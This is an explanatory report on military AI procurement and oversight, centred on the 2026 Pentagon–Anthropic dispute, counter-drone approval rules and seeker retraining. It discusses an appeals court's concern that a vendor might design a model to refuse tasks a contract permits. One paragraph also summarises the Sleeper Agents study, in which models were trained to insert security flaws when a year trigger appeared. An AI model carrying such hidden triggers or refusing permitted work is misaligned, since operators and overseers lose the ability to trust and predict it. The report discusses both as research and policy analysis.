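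Finally, a supplier can become too expensive to replace. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, its planned infantry combat vehicle. Officials told GAO that they had received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The fees would have totalled more than $500 million a year, on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for cheaper licensing. It could refuse because it had not yet built its vehicles, training and test evidence around one company's software. If leaving a supplier later would cost $500 million and a rival would save $50 million a year, the switch would take ten years to pay for itself, so the current supplier could raise its price considerably before switching became worthwhile.

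### When two functions fail together

Suppose an air defence headquarters uses one software function to summarise incoming warnings and another to check planned shots against the list of friendly flights. Each is unavailable 0.5% of the time.

If the failures are independent, both functions are down together 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about 13 minutes a year. If both depend on one model, and all the failures come from that model, they are down together 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. That is 200 times as long, although each function is equally reliable in both cases.

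Sharing only some infrastructure does most of the same harm. Suppose the two functions use different models in one data centre, which is down 0.1% of the time, and the rest of each function's 0.5% downtime comes from its own faults. Both functions are down together about 0.1% of the time, 40 times as often as if their failures were independent. Buying models from two companies therefore does little to prevent joint outages if both models run on the same cloud.

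Shared mistakes are harder to notice than shared outages, because nothing stops working. If one model proposes a target and the same model reviews the proposal, it may misread the same sentence twice, and the officer will see two answers that agree. Models from different companies may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same public text. Testers can measure this by giving two models the same 10,000 cases. If each is wrong on 50 of them and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on an average of only 0.25 cases. If they are both wrong on 20, the second model is a much weaker check than its own error rate suggests.

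### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon broke with one of its main AI suppliers over how it could use the supplier's product, which both sides said worked well. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account and separates the undisputed facts from the disputed ones.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed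 to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as implying that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

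Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

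The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal decision on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products.

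The law that Judge Lin examined defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared attacks through a globalised technology industry. Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk under a different law, which is why two courts have heard the dispute.

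### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

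Her ruling depended partly on whether Anthropic could control Claude after deployment. The Pentagon had warned in its four-page justification that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot view, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Judge Lin found that hard to reconcile with an email of 4 March, in which the official who had written the justification told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

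In April, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it heard the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

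Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the same court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but in their view the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. They also said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

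Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings can stand together because they concern different designations. The Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not ban it from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing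 Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, but the court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

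Other contractors have had trouble working out what the designation means for them. Hegseth's announcement covered all business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, however, government lawyers told Judge Lin's court that the designation before it would not stop a contractor from using Claude on non-Pentagon work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

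### The terms other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break. The wording it published permits use for all lawful purposes and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this kind of safety layer "safety theater".

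The weapons clause adds little to the existing rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to approve every attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Keeping the models in the cloud may do more in practice to limit their use in weapons, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a data centre. But software at headquarters could still use the models to help choose targets.

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. Google's agreement of April 2026 reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose". It is also said to state that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, while giving Google no veto over lawful operations. The companies have not published their full contracts, so outsiders can't tell how far the terms really differ from those Anthropic wanted.

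### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not its vendors, must decide which lawful uses of a weapon or tool are acceptable. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily hold a private company to account for its usage policy. If every supplier set its own conditions, a commander relying on five suppliers would have to check each operation against five private policies as well as the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If a model ever formed part of missile defence, a crew with 17 seconds to decide would not have time to call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business,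 but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work.

The Pentagon's worry about hidden restrictions also has some technical support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer's tests could miss a restriction built in this way, whichever company made the model. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic planned such a restriction.

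Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. Amodei said the company's two exceptions, on weapons and surveillance, concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that it knows their weak points because it trained and tested them. On surveillance, it argues that the law has gaps, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent abuse. Agencies can lawfully obtain many scattered records of a person's movements, purchases and contacts. Each reveals little, but a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people, which legislators did not foresee. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another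 supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

The argument about weapons mixes the question of whether a use is lawful with the separate question of whether the model can do it reliably. A supplier's claim that its model is unreliable for some purpose is much like the operating limits a manufacturer sets for equipment. Testers can check it, and the limit should lapse if a later model passes. The Pentagon can fairly reply that a contractual ban, unlike an ordinary manufacturer's warning, doesn't leave a commander free to exceed the limit in an emergency. A contract could instead require new test evidence and a named official's approval before anyone used the model beyond the stated limit. The company would then supply its knowledge of the model without holding a veto. Anthropic might still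 reasonably refuse to sell on those terms.

The argument about surveillance is over what the law ought to allow, so testing can't settle it. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 restricts the use of AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans, as AP reports, but Anthropic's concern was mainly about surveillance that is currently lawful. Congress could restrict that surveillance by law. Until it does, the Pentagon and each company have to make their own decisions about what to buy or sell.

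Both sides in the Anthropic lawsuits agree that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. They dispute whether it could also designate the company a security risk. A spectator's account of a July hearing, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), mentions a proposal in Congress to stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a security risk for declining contract terms.

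### What GAO found in 13 purchases

Most supplier problems are less dramatic and start when a contract leaves something out. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025. Four of the 13 were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, the targeting aid for the XM-30, and Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure and testing for the Army.

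Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed described the same six difficulties in buying AI. They lacked technical experts, struggled to secure rights to data and intellectual property, and found the ordinary purchasing process too slow. They also had trouble writing requirements, deciding how to test AI before and after purchase, and predicting what it would cost.

The Pentagon first funded Maven without clear written requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts did not define those deliverables well enough. They have since been adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger contracts. Data rights were difficult enough that the programme held a two-day meeting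 about them with its lawyers and contracting staff, who still wanted more training afterwards.

Buying through an existing contract is quicker, but it can leave the buyer with fewer rights. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software this way to help communities plan for disasters, so it could not require the vendor to test the software after the award. In another project to assess damage from aerial images, FEMA had not obtained the rights to share the results with other agencies. A military buyer without such rights might be unable to give a seeker's output to an independent tester or an ally.

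GAO found that the four agencies did not systematically record what they had learned. Officials said they each had to work out how to buy AI on their own. All four agencies agreed with GAO's recommendation that they collect their lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them through a common government repository.

That remedy is sensible but modest, because a buyer still needs enough bargaining power to get a supplier to sign a good clause. The sample was also too small and varied to show how common each problem is across the government. White House budget office guidance from April 2025 already tells agencies to include terms on data rights, testing and lock-in (becoming unable to leave a supplier). But the guidance does not apply to AI bought as part of a national security system, so similar terms are voluntary for military programmes that build such systems.

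### Remedies and what they cost

The government can buy data and test-access rights most cheaply before it awards the contract, while suppliers are still competing. For an interceptor's seeker, the contract could require a list of the training footage, a unit for bench testing, and the raw confidence score behind every label. It should also let the government share all of this with independent testers. Suppliers will charge for these rights, and some may not bid for fear that a rival will see their methods. The government can reduce that fear by letting testers inspect sensitive material without copying it. It also needs staff who can use what it buys, and GAO found that such experts are scarce.

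Open interfaces are published formats that let one company's software replace another's. They make changing suppliers cheaper, but they don't make two products equivalent. If a score of 0.8 means one classifier is right 80% of the time and another is right 60% of the time, the battery will accept both without an error message and make more mistakes with the second. The interface therefore has to define what the numbers mean as well as where they go. Agreeing on this takes time, and the resulting format may later hold back a useful new feature.

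A second qualified supplier protects against withdrawal, outages and high prices. The Pentagon was able to break with Anthropic partly because it had contracts with three other frontier laboratories. Suppose a unit has a 5% chance each year of losing its supplier. If replacement takes 180 days, as in the Pentagon's removal order, the unit loses an average of nine days of service a year. If a second supplier can take over in ten days, the average loss falls to half a day. The nine-day average understates the risk, because the 180 days would come all at once, possibly during a war.

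However, the second product needs its own evidence. A second seeker would need its own 2,995 encounters with light aircraft, because the first seeker's results would not count. Splitting the order between two factories also raises the price of each unit. Buying a second product makes more sense where losing the first would stop the mission than for every tool in a headquarters.

Government-held copies protect against a supplier that withdraws or silently changes its model. Evidence in the California case suggests that this is practical, since deployed Claude models stay fixed until somebody replaces them. However, a frozen copy receives no improvements, running a large model takes expensive hardware and skilled maintenance staff, and the supplier will worry about theft. The copy also keeps whatever the supplier trained into the model before delivery, so the government still has to test for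 restrictions. It also needs a licence to keep using the copy after a dispute, because having the files does not give it the legal right to run them.

Advance notice of model changes costs less. A contract could require 90 days' warning, access to the new model for testing, and continued service from the old one until the tests finish. The supplier will charge for running both versions. Urgent security fixes can't wait 90 days, so the contract needs to exempt them but require the supplier to report exactly what changed. Otherwise the supplier could describe almost any change as a security fix.

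All these arrangements can fail in ways that aren't visible on paper. The backup may use an old message format, or the only engineer who can start it may have left. The best check is to disconnect the main supplier during an exercise and measure how long the unit takes to resume work and how many more mistakes it makes in the meantime. After the order to drop Claude, trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members faced frozen partnerships and had to re-engineer products built with it. Such a rehearsal might have revealed some of those dependencies earlier. Rehearsals take crews away from other training, and nobody should try the first one on a battery that is defending a city.

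Rehearsal helps much less with interceptors, because a new production line takes years to build and qualify. The practical protection is a stockpile, which ties up money, ages in storage and may contain seekers that were never trained or tested against the enemy's latest drones.

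## Fielding, updating and monitoring the system

Stockpiled seekers go out of date because the enemy keeps flying new types of drones, so engineers have to keep changing weapons that crews already use. After each change, the crew relies partly on evidence about an earlier version. Somebody has to decide how much of that evidence still applies, sometimes while the base is under attack.

### What a crew should receive with the system

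The hypothetical interceptor drone should arrive with a short file that its crew can use and its commander can enforce. The file starts with the approved operating envelope, in terms the crew can check before launch, such as target types, distances and weather. It then lists known faults, each with an instruction so that crews don't have to devise their own remedies. If the seeker performs poorly in low sun, for example, the instruction could be "do not launch within an hour of sunrise if a light aircraft is within 5 km".

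Crews also need to be qualified on the particular system. The Department of War describes a 2026 exercise that trained and certified instructors on a drone system called Bumblebee. A certificate should name the software version the crew trained on, because an update can change what the weapon ignores or when it breaks off an attack.

The system should record its software version, the radar track, every label with its confidence score, the steering commands and the operator's inputs, all timed by the same clock. Without a common clock, investigators can't tell whether the operator pressed stop before or after the seeker changed targets.

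Conditions for withdrawing the system work best as numbers set in advance. The interceptor's safety case allowed for a seeker that mistakes 6 light aircraft in 1,000 for drones, and about eight encounters with light aircraft were expected at the airfield over three months. At those rates, the chance of any wrong attack in that period is about 5%, so a single one would justify suspending launches near light aircraft. The file should also record who can order the suspension and what will defend the base in the meantime, because a commander with no alternative will probably keep launching.

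### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a five-page memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. It gives a central role to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. The main rules appear in Executive Gov and in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement:

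- Services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share the result.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials should issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while staff complete the longer-term paperwork.
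- If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, use or test result, officials must use its documents to speed up their own decision. This is called reciprocity.
- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request has to sign an explanation, which goes to JIATF-401, and a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must tell Hegseth's office.

The Pentagon says the memo doesn't change the rules on using these systems in operations and doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. It also says that a delivery doesn't count as a success until operators have the training and permissions to use the system lawfully and safely. Many acquisition programmes could usefully adopt that rule.

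The memo responds to a real problem. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that drone incursions over US military bases rose from 230 in the year to September 2024 to about 420 in roughly the same period a year later, though better reporting may explain part of that rise. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2026 that "a large percentage of installations do not have the operational approval" to use counter-drone systems, and that the paperwork differed drastically between services.

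A tested jammer protects nobody until it is fielded, and repeating an identical review reveals almost nothing new. Hegseth made the general argument in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), writing that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

A corrected copy, dated 5 November, changed the memo's legal arrangements. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the first version gave a role to a deputy general counsel who handles the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes. The corrected copy removes that role, along with a line saying the lawyer would help to coordinate "a fielding review". It also sends completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through JIATF-401's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

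The deletion may only correct an organisational error, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon abolished the fielding review. But JIATF-401 now coordinates safety reviews, receives the reasons for refusals and passes on the legal reviews, though its main job is to field counter-drone systems quickly. A lawyer outside the task force would have been better placed to object.

### How a shortcut can carry an untested assumption

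The rule against repeating safety reviews depends on people noticing when a weapon's surroundings change. Suppose reviewers approve the interceptor for "defence of a fixed site" at a desert base, where a light aircraft is in view in one launch out of 50. The service then sends it to a coastal base beside a flying club, where the figure is one in five. The system, configuration and stated use are the same, but the risk to light aircraft is ten times as high.

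The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* describes how border officers near El Paso, Texas, used a laser on loan from the Pentagon in February 2026 to shoot at what they took for drug cartels' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons. Nobody had coordinated the shots with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport. The laser worked, but its new users were firing it in a place with different air traffic and objects in the sky.

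Fast legal reviews can miss errors that begin outside the weapon. Executive Gov reports that systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. That is reasonable for a microphone that only alerts a guard. But if the microphone's software labels a sound "attack drone" and an interceptor launches because of that label, the sensor has helped choose the target. A lawyer who reviews only the interceptor won't see how often the label is wrong.

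Testers who grant interim approval assume that someone will collect the missing evidence. If they approve the interceptor for 90 days after flying it only in dry weather, someone has to schedule flights in rain before the approval expires. Otherwise, officials will still lack that evidence on day 90, and they will be tempted to renew the approval because the base will by then depend on the weapon. An interim approval should therefore list the tests still due and lapse if nobody runs them.

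Reciprocity is safest for facts that don't depend on the setting, such as whether a battery catches fire. It is riskier for a seeker that the Army tested over fields and the Navy wants to use at sea, where the lens collects salt and sunlight glints off the waves. Standards may also differ between services. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New DoD Policy* reports that Hegseth told each service in a 2025 memo to write its own airworthiness and release standards for small drones. A service that accepts another's approval may therefore unknowingly accept a lower standard.

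Counting delay as a risk corrects a bias toward refusal, since an official who blocks a useful weapon is rarely blamed for what a drone later destroys. But it may create a bias toward approval, because a refusal needs a signed explanation and the Pentagon's announcement mentions no such requirement for an approval. It would be fairer to require a short statement of both risks for either decision.

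There is little direct evidence so far that haste has caused accidents. CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* quotes a memo that an Army explosives-safety specialist wrote after a drone's explosive device injured a soldier. The specialist wrote that the Pentagon was in such a rush that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". An Army special operations spokeswoman dismissed this as opinion with no basis in fact. One disputed memo isn't conclusive, though the specialist's job is to notice such problems.

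Two recent arrangements could limit the danger. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that JIATF-401 will keep a central store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. If each entry states the test conditions, new users can compare them with their local traffic and weather. Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* describes an agreement of November 2026 that lets the FAA help assess the safety of proposed systems. The FAA can recommend changes and restrict airspace, but the article doesn't mention a power to veto systems.

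### Retraining the seeker for jet drones

If the enemy starts sending jet-powered drones, engineers may retrain the interceptor's seeker to recognise them. Training on the new footage adjusts the numerical weights the network already uses to recognise older targets, so the network can get worse at recognising those. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old footage into the new training reduces it but doesn't rule it out.

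These invented results show how an average can hide the loss:

| | Old version recognises | New version recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drones | 96% | 90% |
| Jet drones | 40% | 94% |
| Test set with 70% propeller drones and 30% jets | 79% | 91% |
| Real attacks with 95% propeller drones and 5% jets | 93% | 90% |

The update raises the average on the test set by 12 points, but it would leave the base facing these attacks worse off. The seeker misses two and a half times as many propeller drones as before, and these make up nearly all of the attack. The update is better overall only if jets make up more than 10% of the targets.

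Testers also have to check how the seeker responds to objects it should not target. Suppose they run both versions on the same 1,000 recorded encounters with light aircraft, and the old version makes two mistakes while the new one makes nine. The new version corrects one old mistake and makes eight new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split of eight to one or worse against the new one would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A likely explanation is that small jets and jet drones have similar exhausts.

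This increase invalidates the safety case's claim of fewer than one attack on a light aircraft per 10,000 launches. An aircraft is in view in one launch out of 50, so nine mistakes in 1,000 give a best estimate of 1.8 attacks per 10,000 launches. Closing the airspace for part of the day was enough to support the claim for the old version. For the new version, it would cut the best estimate to 0.9, but the cautious figure would still be about 1.6.

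The programme doesn't have to repeat every test:

| Earlier evidence | Does it still hold? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, battery and storage tests | Yes, if the hardware is unchanged | Check only the extra stress of chasing faster targets |
| Local radar records of light aircraft | Yes | Nothing |
| Labels on the independent images | No | Rerun all of them, including old targets, on the interceptor's own processor |
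| Simulated interceptions | No | Rerun them with the new model and add jets |
| 40 flights in which the interceptor broke off after losing its target | Partly, because the code is the same but the seeker may now lose targets at different moments | Repeat a few flights |
| Trials with ordinary crews | Partly | Check that crews can predict what the new version will chase |

Computers can finish the reruns overnight, so testers have little excuse for skipping them. New flights should concentrate on jets, light aircraft, and any cell of the test matrix where the two versions often disagree. Testers also need to add new footage to the independent set, because it gradually loses its independence if engineers keep choosing updates by their scores on it.

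### When a change needs fresh approval

Neither Directive 3000.09's rule on changed weapons nor the counter-drone memo's "material change" test sets a numerical threshold, but a programme can set its own in the original approval. The approval might let testers release an update themselves if the targets and operating envelope stay the same, recognition of drones falls by no more than one point in any cell, and mistakes about light aircraft don't increase.

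The jet update meets none of the three conditions, so it needs new safety and legal reviews, and a new senior review if the original weapon needed one. In an emergency, a commander could ask for interim approval to use the new version only at bases that face many jets and have no light aircraft nearby. Other bases would keep the old version. Each launcher would then need a clear version label, and crews would need a tested way to reinstall the old software.

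Testers should always compare an update with the version that officials approved, as well as with the previous version. Ten updates that each lowered performance on propeller drones by half a point would all pass a one-point limit, but together they would lower it by five points.

### The software instruction of September 2026

Engineers increasingly use AI to write a weapon's ordinary code too. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed rules for this on 31 August, and they took effect on 8 September (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The rules are part of the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which covers nearly all the department's software, including software embedded in weapons.

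The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, and developers remain fully accountable for the result. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

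These are sound rules, but a reviewer can approve code without understanding it, just as an operator can approve a target without understanding why it was chosen. If an AI tool writes a change that treats the radar's distance in feet as metres, then writes a test with the same mistake, the code will pass. The instruction's review rule also covers AI-written tests, but this helps only if the reviewer compares the test with the radar's specification. An independent test with a real radar message would be a better check.

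The rule on human approval is less suited to retraining, because a person can approve a retrained model's test results but can't review its weights line by line. A separate clause is more suitable because it requires performance benchmarks for every "AI-enabled capability", checks before deployment and continuous monitoring in operation.

The record-keeping rule may also be narrower than it appears. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* mentions a draft, apparently of the same instruction, that introduced an "AI bill of materials" listing models and training data. The final text covers datasets used "to generate or test software", which clearly includes data for a coding tool but less clearly includes the footage used to train a seeker. A careful programme would record both kinds of data.

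The instruction exempts software that the Pentagon funds as research or a prototype until it enters acquisition or operational use. The rules therefore apply to a prototype interceptor once a unit takes it into combat, but by then the engineers may no longer know which footage they used to train it.

### Watching the system in service

Continuous monitoring needs people and money after the programme has delivered the weapon. KJZZ reports that three of ten project officials told congressional auditors they didn't know whether this monitoring would happen.

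Monitoring staff look for drift, a gradual change in a system's performance or in the conditions it meets. Even without knowing what each target really was, they can track how far away the seeker first detects something, how often it loses a target, how often it disagrees with the ground radar, and how confident its labels are. If 5% of labels had low confidence in testing but 20 of the last 200 did in service, chance alone would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time. The cause might be a dirty lens, winter light or a new kind of drone, so somebody has to look at the pictures to find out.

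Too many alarms would defeat the purpose of monitoring. If software checks all 648 cells of the test matrix every week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise six or seven false alarms a week on average. To reduce that number, staff could watch the most dangerous cells closely and combine the rest into fewer checks. Confidence measures will still miss a decoy that the seeker labels "drone" with 95% confidence, because neither the label nor the score looks unusual.

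Near-miss reports can reveal errors that the system makes with high confidence. If crews stop nine out of ten mistaken attacks on light aircraft, the first such error has a 90% chance of being a near miss instead of a crash. Crews will report it only if they don't expect to be punished for an honest mistake. If a unit reports no near misses in months of heavy use, people have probably stopped reporting them, though the weapon may be excellent.

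Engineers can also test a new version of the software by feeding it recorded sensor data from past engagements. This shows what the new version would have labelled differently, at no risk to anyone. But once the new version would have steered differently, the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen, so engineers need a simulator for the rest of the engagement.

The logs are a biased sample because the most complete records come from flights with a good link and from weapons that missed and were recovered. Sending a small summary of the label, confidence and range every second would preserve more evidence from flights whose links fail late.

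### When nobody knows what the weapon hit

In war, operators often cannot confirm what they destroyed, because the wreckage may burn, sink or fall behind enemy lines. Suppose interceptors destroy 500 objects in a month, and search teams identify the remains of 98 drones and two large birds. If the other 400 objects had the same mix, the error rate is 2%. If nothing is known about them, the rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to just over 80%.

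The high end is implausible, but the 2% may still be wrong because remains are easier to find near the base and in daylight, and large drones leave more of them than birds do. Searching thoroughly after a randomly chosen one in ten interceptions would give a better estimate than using a larger number of remains that were easy to find. Where a search is too dangerous, two analysts could judge what the target was from radar and video, without seeing the seeker's label.

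Drones that the system misses are easier to count when they hit something, because staff can match each explosion to the logs and see whether the seeker had labelled the drone a bird. Staff may never count a missed drone that crashes in an empty field.

Unverified results also damage the next version of the model. If the seeker attacks 20 birds and the log records 20 destroyed drones, engineers may use that footage as examples of drones. The retrained seeker will then attack similar birds with more confidence, and it will score higher on a test that uses the same wrong labels. Only footage that somebody has checked independently should go into the training or test data.

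### Who investigates, and what the public learns

After a serious accident, US forces often run two separate investigations. A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat, and the services keep its witness statements confidential so that people will speak freely. A command or legal investigation establishes facts and responsibility, and the services can publish its report with classified material removed. If an interceptor brought down a civil aircraft in the United States, civilian investigators would normally also have a role.

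Smaller incidents may get much less attention. In the case that prompted the Army specialist's warning, the explosive device went off inside a building as a soldier tried to disconnect it, cutting his face and arm and giving him a concussion. The Army's central safety office told CBS News that it had received no request to investigate, and that it investigates only incidents that cause a death, a permanent injury or damage above a certain dollar value.

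That kind of threshold suits ordinary accidents, where the harm roughly reflects the seriousness of the fault, but not trained software. A seeker that locks on to a rescue helicopter and misses causes no damage, but every copy of it may make the same mistake. For these weapons, any lock on a friendly or civil aircraft should trigger an investigation by someone outside the unit and the manufacturer, whether or not anyone was hurt. The investigators should be able to replay the log and warn every other unit with the same software version.

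Public disclosure varies from case to case. The Navy published its investigations of the Truman strike group, including the Gettysburg's shots at friendly jets, about a year after the event. No findings seem to be public on the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait. CBS News learned of the drone accident from a memo it obtained. The Pentagon could publish a yearly count of wrong attacks and near misses for each type of weapon, and say how many led to a software change or a withdrawal.

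## How Congress, auditors and independent testers check the Pentagon

People outside a weapons programme can learn about its failures even when the Pentagon publishes nothing. Several bodies have legal powers to find out, but those powers differ:

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's defence committees | Reports and notices that the law requires, including classified parts, and testimony | New laws, conditions on money, and answers under subpoena |
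| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most Pentagon records, including classified ones | Access to records, but no action on its recommendations |
| DOT&E, the operational test office | Test plans and data | Better operational test plans for major weapons, but not the cancellation of a weapon |
| Pentagon inspector general | Internal records and interviews | A formal reply from managers |

Congress, auditors and independent testers cannot simply order a commander to stop using a weapon. Congress comes closest because it can forbid spending on the weapon, but that takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

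### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and often orders the Pentagon to report on something. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* reproduces one such order. By 31 December 2025, and every year until the end of 2029, the Defense Secretary must send the defence committees four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

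- weapons that senior officials approved under Directive 3000.09, with dates;
- weapons that received a waiver of that senior review, with dates;
- weapons still under review;
- weapons that officials reviewed and did not approve.

While Congress was finishing this provision, DefenseScoop (2024) noted that Pentagon officials had been "tight-lipped publicly" about which weapons had gone through the reviews. The lists must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Public sources don't show whether the first report arrived on time.

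The lists cover only weapons that need senior review. The airfield gun described earlier is exempt, so it would not be listed. An interceptor drone that searches only for the one radar track its operator chose would also be left out, because it probably counts as semi-autonomous. The same drone would be listed if it patrolled a front line and picked its own targets. If a service classified a weapon wrongly, the committees could not tell from the lists. Congress could fix this by requiring a fifth list of weapons that a service judged exempt, with the exemption it relied on. The directive already calls for that decision in writing, so the extra work would be small.

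Although section 1066 is titled "Reports on approval and deployment", the lists don't have to include deployment locations, test results or mistaken attacks.

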